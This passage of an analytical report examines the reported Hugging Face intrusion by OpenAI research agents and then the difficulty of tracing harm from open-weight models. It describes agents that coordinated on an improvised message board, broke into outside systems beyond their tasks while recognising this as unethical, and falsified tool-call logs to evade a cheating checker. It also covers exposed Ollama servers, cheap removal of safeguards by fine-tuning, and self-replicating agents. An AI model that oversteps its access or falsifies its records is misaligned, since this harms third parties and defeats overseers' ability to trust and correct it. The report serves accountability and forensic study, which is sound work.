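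The two descriptions are compatible, but they raise different questions about responsibility. Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet. He also thinks the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, a possibility Hugging Face could not have ruled out for four days in July.

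The evidence inside OpenAI could also have misled an investigator who saw only part of it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an improvised message board. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face joined after the attack had started, and many took assignments from other agents. A late arrival's transcript would therefore contain text from outside its task followed by an attack, which looks very much like a prompt injection.

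METR and its partner, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant traffic. They did this to check whether their data was complete, but the result is also evidence against an outside author. It can't rule out an outsider who wrote very little. If an outsider had written 1% of the messages, there would be a 37% chance that the sample included none of them.

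The origin of the board is better evidence. The board's first message came from an agent whose reasoning trace survives. The agent spent hours on its task, concluded that the task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same internal server, and decided to ask them for help. No outsider appears in that sequence. Under the official instructions, agents could use only one specified vulnerability and would fail if they used another route, so the instructions don't explain the attack either.

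### The METR and Redwood investigation

Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

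For the first two of their three visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting them this way could easily make the agents look more single-minded than they were. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI supplied a much better sample of nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit.

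Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. They included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated these times themselves. Without those estimates, it would be hard to tell which agent had influenced which.

They also couldn't run the research model, which made up about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had stopped all use of it on 25 July and moved its weights into restricted storage, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was sensible containment and preserved the weights, but it meant nobody could rerun the original model to check, for instance, whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been possible.

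Each transcript ran to millions of words, too many for the investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but some errors went unnoticed for a while. The raw material confused even the investigators, who thought until their third visit that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects rather than an agent's name.

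The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They noticed no case of deliberate deception, but weren't confident that they would have. Using another company's model would have avoided at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, though that model might have made just as many ordinary mistakes.

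OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only 7 to 13 July, the part of the agreed period on which the work concentrated. The investigators did not examine the earlier activity in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen, which METR's July proposal had included.

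OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of those quotations in the published version, and the rest were paraphrased or left out. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The investigators were positive about their access overall, called the exercise an excellent precedent, and thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. In a footnote to METR's longer version of the report, they write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

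Critics have been harder on OpenAI's own report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that it includes essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words and nothing about what OpenAI's employees were thinking. He also believes the company treats a deep problem as mostly routine. The missing model reasoning matters most for the evidence, because without it, a reader of OpenAI's report alone has to accept its description of the agents' motives. METR's report partly fills this gap, but METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't try to confirm it.

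The limits on scope seem to me more serious than the redactions.

A missing quotation can make a conclusion harder to check, but the agreed questions did not allow any conclusion about how training had produced the behaviour.

### Records that the agents falsified

The agents wrongly believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record, and some succeeded. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), the record of a tool call didn't match what had happened.

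Every falsified entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test, and none was used to hide something important. But skilful falsifications would be harder to spot, so 7% is a minimum. The investigators also saw agents try to delete earlier entries from transcripts and the message board, but found no attempt that had worked.

An investigation can treat a tool-call log as independent evidence only if the agent can't interfere with the software that writes it. Tamper-evident logging wouldn't have exposed these entries, because they were false when they were written rather than altered later.

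Two things limited the damage. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning traces, where they often discussed the tampering openly. An agent trying to deceive people, and not just a scoring program, might be more careful. Investigators could also compare the transcripts with records that OpenAI's agents had not written, such as Hugging Face's platform logs. Those records weren't perfectly safe either, because the agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. But to hide an action, an agent would have had to alter both sets of records consistently.

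### What came out later

OpenAI's report dates the first relevant activity to 8 May, when an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete without the internet, and tried to get around the restriction on its access. Within a week, other agents were leaving one another notes on the internal server. On 13 May, one of them used someone's publicly exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a file. There was separate activity on Hugging Face on 26 May, but OpenAI has found no evidence connecting it with the July intrusion.

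Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on what the company missed, and OpenAI's own chronology bears this out:

- **Around 26 May**, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **On 27 June**, responders linked an alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
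- **On 5 July**, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the internal server. They took it offline and kept a copy of its storage. Cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.

The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand why the message board mattered. The records existed, but the people who could have connected them had only part of the information.

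Outsiders found more traces in September. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) reported that six groups of independent investigators had found OpenAI agents communicating through websites that the company hadn't disclosed. On 25 September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* presented more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that its researchers had recovered from public web links. Hugging Face confirmed that the pieces matched material from its own investigation. It had known that the agents used such links, but not about this collection, which had been public for over two months.

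These traces are valuable because neither company selected them. They support the earlier account of what the agents did and include attempts to remove evidence. They can't establish the cause because they contain the agents' code but not the full instructions and reasoning behind it.

OpenAI is still finding other incidents in its review. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company is analysing about 50 petabytes of data, which could take months. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), the figure of 100 counts notices sent by 26 September, not break-ins. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes conduct ranging from bypassing access controls to "agent spam", OpenAI's name for unwanted posts on other people's websites.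 The Hugging Face intrusion remains the most severe case the company has identified.

### What established an internal cause

The strongest evidence came from the transcripts and the message board together. The attack wasn't part of the task instructions, and the surviving reasoning traces show agents developing the plan step by step. The messages that recruited others came overwhelmingly from OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's logs confirmed that the actions took place, which was important because some of the transcripts contain false entries.

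Agents had also behaved similarly during unrelated tasks in May, so an attacker who tampered only with ExploitGym would be a poor explanation. Two models were involved, which makes a secret change to one model's weights less likely to be the whole cause, although the two may have shared training data.

The evidence also favours misbehaviour over an innocent mistake. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. The impossible tasks and the weaknesses in OpenAI's internal server contributed, but neither explains why the agents went ahead after recognising this. The published investigations don't establish how training produced that willingness. They also don't report a search for poisoned training data, so the evidence that no outsider instructed the agents is much stronger than the evidence that no outsider influenced their training.

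Without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face would still have had a detailed log, a storage account and a server name. The natural conclusion would have been that an unknown criminal had used a jailbroken or open-weight model to break in. The server name might have led investigators to OpenAI, but OpenAI might have seemed to be a second victim, since the agents had attacked its systems too. The public links found in September would have been equally consistent with that explanation.

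## Open-weight models with no accountable operator

Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI had kept its transcripts and got in touch. If the agents had used a downloaded model on a server rented under a false name, there might have been no company to get in touch.

People can run an open-weight model on a rented server, a home computer or a machine they have broken into. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer then can't observe how people use the model or trace misuse to its source.

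The evidence is missing because nobody can identify the operator. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can still keep records. If the invoice company runs an open-weight model on its own server, it can save every prompt, answer and tool call, just as a closed provider can. Some companies also host open-weight models for paying customers and keep logs that link each request to an account.

### What disappears with the operator

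Suppose an outside agent breaks into the invoice company's server and copies its list of suppliers. How much the company can learn depends on who was running the agent's model:

| Evidence | A known company runs the model | Nobody can identify the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Shows which account started the session | No provider has one |
| Inference log | Contains the prompts and answers, if the company saved them | May exist on an unknown machine, where the operator can delete it |
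| Reference copy of the weights | The approved version and its hash | The public original, but no signed record of any changes |
| System prompt | In the settings and their history | Unknown |
| Someone to question | Staff with contractual or legal duties | Nobody |
| Link between sessions | One account may connect several attacks | Each victim sees a separate incident |

Without an account to find, a promising way to trace agents also fails. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised investigator place a distinctive text, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The company hosting the model then searches its logs from a narrow period for that text and finds the account. If operators filter or rewrite what their agent reads, the researchers use combinations of topic and style that the agent needs for its task.

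When the operator runs the model privately, there is no host whose logs anyone could search for the planted code. But if police later seized a computer and found the code in an agent's saved memory, they could connect that computer to the incident.

### Why an attack, a hijacking and misbehaviour look alike

The theft of the supplier list could have happened in at least three ways:

- The operator told the agent to steal the list.
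- The operator asked for a harmless price comparison, and a planted instruction on a web page redirected the agent.
- The operator asked for the same price comparison, and the model broke in without anyone telling it to.

The company's logs could contain the same connection, commands and copied file in each case. The differences would be in the system prompt, the context window and the reasoning trace, which are all on the operator's machine. The company's evidence therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any two of these explanations.

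A ransom demand would show that somebody wanted money, but that person could have either run the agent or hijacked it. The company could plant a harmless instruction to see whether the agent obeys. If it obeyed, a hijacking would be more plausible, but the test wouldn't show that one had happened.

An open-weight model may have no operator in control by the time it causes harm. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that current open-weight models could break into simple targets and copy themselves there. The copies might look identical whether a person launched the agent deliberately or it started copying itself on its own initiative. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that used only a local model, so no outside provider could have monitored it or cut it off. An investigator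 who traced an attack by such a worm to its source would probably find another victim's computer.

### How many models run outside any provider's control

Nobody can count models on private machines. The available surveys count servers that their owners have left open to the internet, usually ones that use Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), Ollama has no built-in authentication, and its maintainers don't plan to add any.

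*Silent Brothers*, a survey by Censys, which scans the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, reports the largest count, with 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. More than 48% of the hosts advertised support for tool calls, so an agent could have used them to choose actions. At least 201 had a standard system prompt that removed the model's safety rules, but the scan could detect only some of the prompts.

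That total can mislead, because it includes every host that appeared at any point, and 36% appeared only once. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year, ending in February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses in total but only about 10,500 to 16,800 on any one day. Half the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. One server can also change its address and be counted several times.

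Other counts are closer to the daily figure. LeakIX found 12,269 servers, and Censys's *Ollama Drama* identified about 10,600 with high confidence. More than a quarter of the servers Censys found didn't use Ollama's default port, the only one that Xu and colleagues scanned, so their daily figure is probably too low. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports more than 25,000 servers for April 2026, about 7,600 of them in the EU. That count came from the search engine Shodan, where the same query had found only 1,139 in September 2025. Better indexing probably explains part of the increase.

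These surveys are better evidence of how many machines a stranger could use than of how many agents lack an accountable operator, which they don't measure. Many of the servers probably belong to companies and hobbyists who misconfigured them, while a careful criminal would hide a server from such scans. SentinelLABS notes that an attacker can send work to an exposed server and leave the owner to pay for the electricity. If the agent that stole the supplier list had done this, tracing its model would have led to a server owner who knew nothing about the agent.

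People are looking for such servers. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that decoy AI servers recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Analysts thought most of this activity was reconnaissance for later attacks.

SentinelLABS couldn't classify 16% to 19% of the hosts it studied by type of network, depending on the method, and calls nearly a fifth of the infrastructure anonymous. "Anonymous" seems too strong, since an address that a database doesn't categorize still belongs to some network, whose operator may know the customer. The remaining hosts aren't necessarily easy to attribute either, because a label such as "cloud" doesn't identify who rented the machine.

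### Altered copies without a history

Removing a model's safeguards is cheap. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that in tests by outside teams, the most resistant safeguards withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even a safeguard that survives thousands of steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars to undo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that fine-tuning also removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. That is a fair point about safety, but the fine-tuning went through OpenAI's service, so the company could have kept a record of it.

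10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face, from January 2024 to March 2026, whose publishers had deliberately removed safety training. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, 52% of them from three accounts. Production rose from about 89 new models a month to 338 after a tool released in late 2025 automated the removal.

The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. They classified a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

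Copies of a model often stay online after the original is removed. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but other people's copies can remain under different names and on other sites. An investigator may therefore find a copy when the original page is gone, along with any description of how the model was made.

10a Labs couldn't identify the base model for 777 of 12,360 repositories, or about 6%. That figure understates how much is missing from the records, because a page can name the base model and still omit the training data, the settings and the order of the changes. The records for the quantized models described earlier had similar gaps.

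Investigators also get little help from developers. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025, and none mentioned methods for tracing a model's later copies. The developers may have used such methods without reporting them.

### What an investigator can still find

Chocron and colleagues think existing methods are good enough to solve individual cases. Investigators can combine platform records, server logs, payments and court orders to trace the harm to a person. But each case requires a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents much faster than people can investigate them.

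The most valuable find is the machine that ran the model. Its disk may contain the altered weights, the system prompt, and the agent's memory and transcripts, which together could restore most of the missing evidence. If the machine was hijacked, its owner has good reason to cooperate, though the intruder may have encrypted or deleted the files. If the agent only used a stranger's model server, its prompts and memory may be on another machine.

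The investigator can next ask cloud companies, which may know who rented an address, how they paid and where they signed in from. Ten hosting providers accounted for 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations, so requests to a few companies could cover a large share of exposed servers. The investigator has to ask quickly and give the exact time, because the same address may belong to another customer a week later. The customer may also have used a stolen identity or card.

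An internet provider can often match one of its residential IP addresses to a household, but this doesn't show that anyone there ran the agent. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can route traffic through exposed home machines so that it looks like an ordinary person's.

Clues to the base model are usually much weaker evidence. Suppose the lineage tests described earlier suggest that the agent used a Llama model, and a suspect's server has one. Llama models made up 46% of all the model listings in Xu and colleagues' survey. If a randomly chosen server had a 46% chance of containing one, the match would have a likelihood ratio of

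1 / 0.46 ≈ 2.2

The real ratio may be lower, since servers often contain several models. A match with an unusual fine-tune would be far more informative. But the investigator would need enough of the agent's output to recognise one from outside, and a victim may have only a list of commands.

### What public weights make easier

Public weights also let anyone run the original model thousands of times, inspect its activations, and repeat another expert's tests, which closed providers rarely allow. The developer can't withdraw the model from people who already have a copy. METR did not have this freedom with the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

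These advantages are greatest when the investigator has recovered the altered copy and can compare it with the public original. With a closed model, normally only the provider can make that comparison.

If an investigator can't get the altered copy, the original may be a poor substitute, because the operator may have removed safeguards that would have prevented the harm. The investigator could test popular altered versions to see what such models can do, but that wouldn't establish what this one did. Public weights also don't help much in searching for poisoned training data, because most releases don't include the dataset, as Tse and colleagues note.

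A known company that runs an unaltered open-weight model and saves every context window may have better evidence than a closed provider's customer, because it has both the logs and the model and can let an independent expert examine them. A general restriction on open weights would take these models, and the evidence they make possible, away from careful operators as well as criminals.

### Proposals to restore the evidence

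Signed releases take little effort and raise few privacy concerns, but someone who alters the model can leave the signature out. A watermark built into the weights is harder to remove. But according to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model can make current watermarks undetectable. Tse and colleagues still think such watermarks make anonymous misuse harder. Even a watermark that survived would identify only the model, not the person running it.

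**Records kept by hosting platforms** could help identify people, but some records would be more useful than others. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. A list of everyone who downloaded it would include far too many innocent people to identify a suspect, and anyone could stay off the list by getting a copy elsewhere.

Checking the people who upload altered models would be much less intrusive. 10a Labs found roughly 2,000 accounts that had produced or repackaged models without safeguards, with some overlap. A platform could verify these publishers and keep the hashes and a restricted copy of any model it removed. If police later found the same file on a disk, they could trace it to its publisher. Determined publishers would move to a platform without such checks, but some careless ones would probably stay.

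**Customer checks by compute providers** come closer to identifying the person running the model. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power, which an operator may have to rent. The checks would help less with smaller models that run on a laptop, and 41% of the altered models in 10a Labs' data had only 3 to 8 billion weights. Operators could also evade the checks by using stolen identities, small foreign hosts or hijacked machines. Checking every customer would burden many people with no connection to AI, so it would make more sense to start with those who rent large numbers of AI processors.

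**Logging by default** would help most with operators who have nothing to hide. Software for running models could save the context window and tool calls unless the owner switched this off. A criminal would switch it off, but many owners seem to change little after installation. Xu and colleagues found that, for five security flaws, at most 2.9% of the addresses with a vulnerable version later had a repaired one. Default logging could also record a stranger using an exposed server, if the stranger couldn't delete the log.

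The privacy risk is serious, because these logs would contain everything the owner had typed. On a server without authentication, poorly designed logging could let anyone read them. The software would have to make the logs inaccessible through its public interface, limit how long it stored the text, and preferably require a password for outside connections. A password would also make borrowing harder. Cloud companies could help by warning customers whose servers are exposed, as Xu and colleagues recommend.

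Making companies liable for harm could encourage them to keep records. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that this would not address non-commercial misuse, and a victim can't sue an operator without first identifying one.

Of these measures, safer default settings and better records at large cloud companies seem the most useful for their cost. They would help investigators find the cause of many accidents and some careless attacks. A careful criminal who runs a small model at home could still avoid all of these measures.

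### The EU AI Act's open-source exemptions

The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from most of its rules. The exemption doesn't apply to high-risk systems, to prohibited uses, or to systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots and image generators. A company that uses an open-source model to screen job applicants will therefore have the same logging duties as one that uses a closed model.

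Separate rules cover the developers of general-purpose models. If a model's licence is free and open-source and its weights, architecture and usage information are public, the developer doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A licence that forbids commercial use, for example, doesn't qualify, even if the weights are public.

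The documentation exemption also doesn't cover models that the Act classes as a systemic risk, generally the most capable ones. Their developers have to test them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. But developers can report only the incidents they learn about. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release. The code therefore emphasises safeguards before release and clear documentation.

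The Act doesn't require developers to make downloaded models traceable or require software such as Ollama to keep logs. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as deployers, so a hobbyist running an agent at home doesn't have to record what it does.

Someone who alters a model can become its legal provider, but only if the change is significant. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing safeguards for tens of dollars would use far less than that, even though it may matter more to a victim than a change that takes much more computing power, such as improving the model's French.

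Narrowing the exemptions could improve the records of developers and companies that already obey the law. It would do little to help the company whose supplier list was stolen. The Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, and the company doesn't know who they are.
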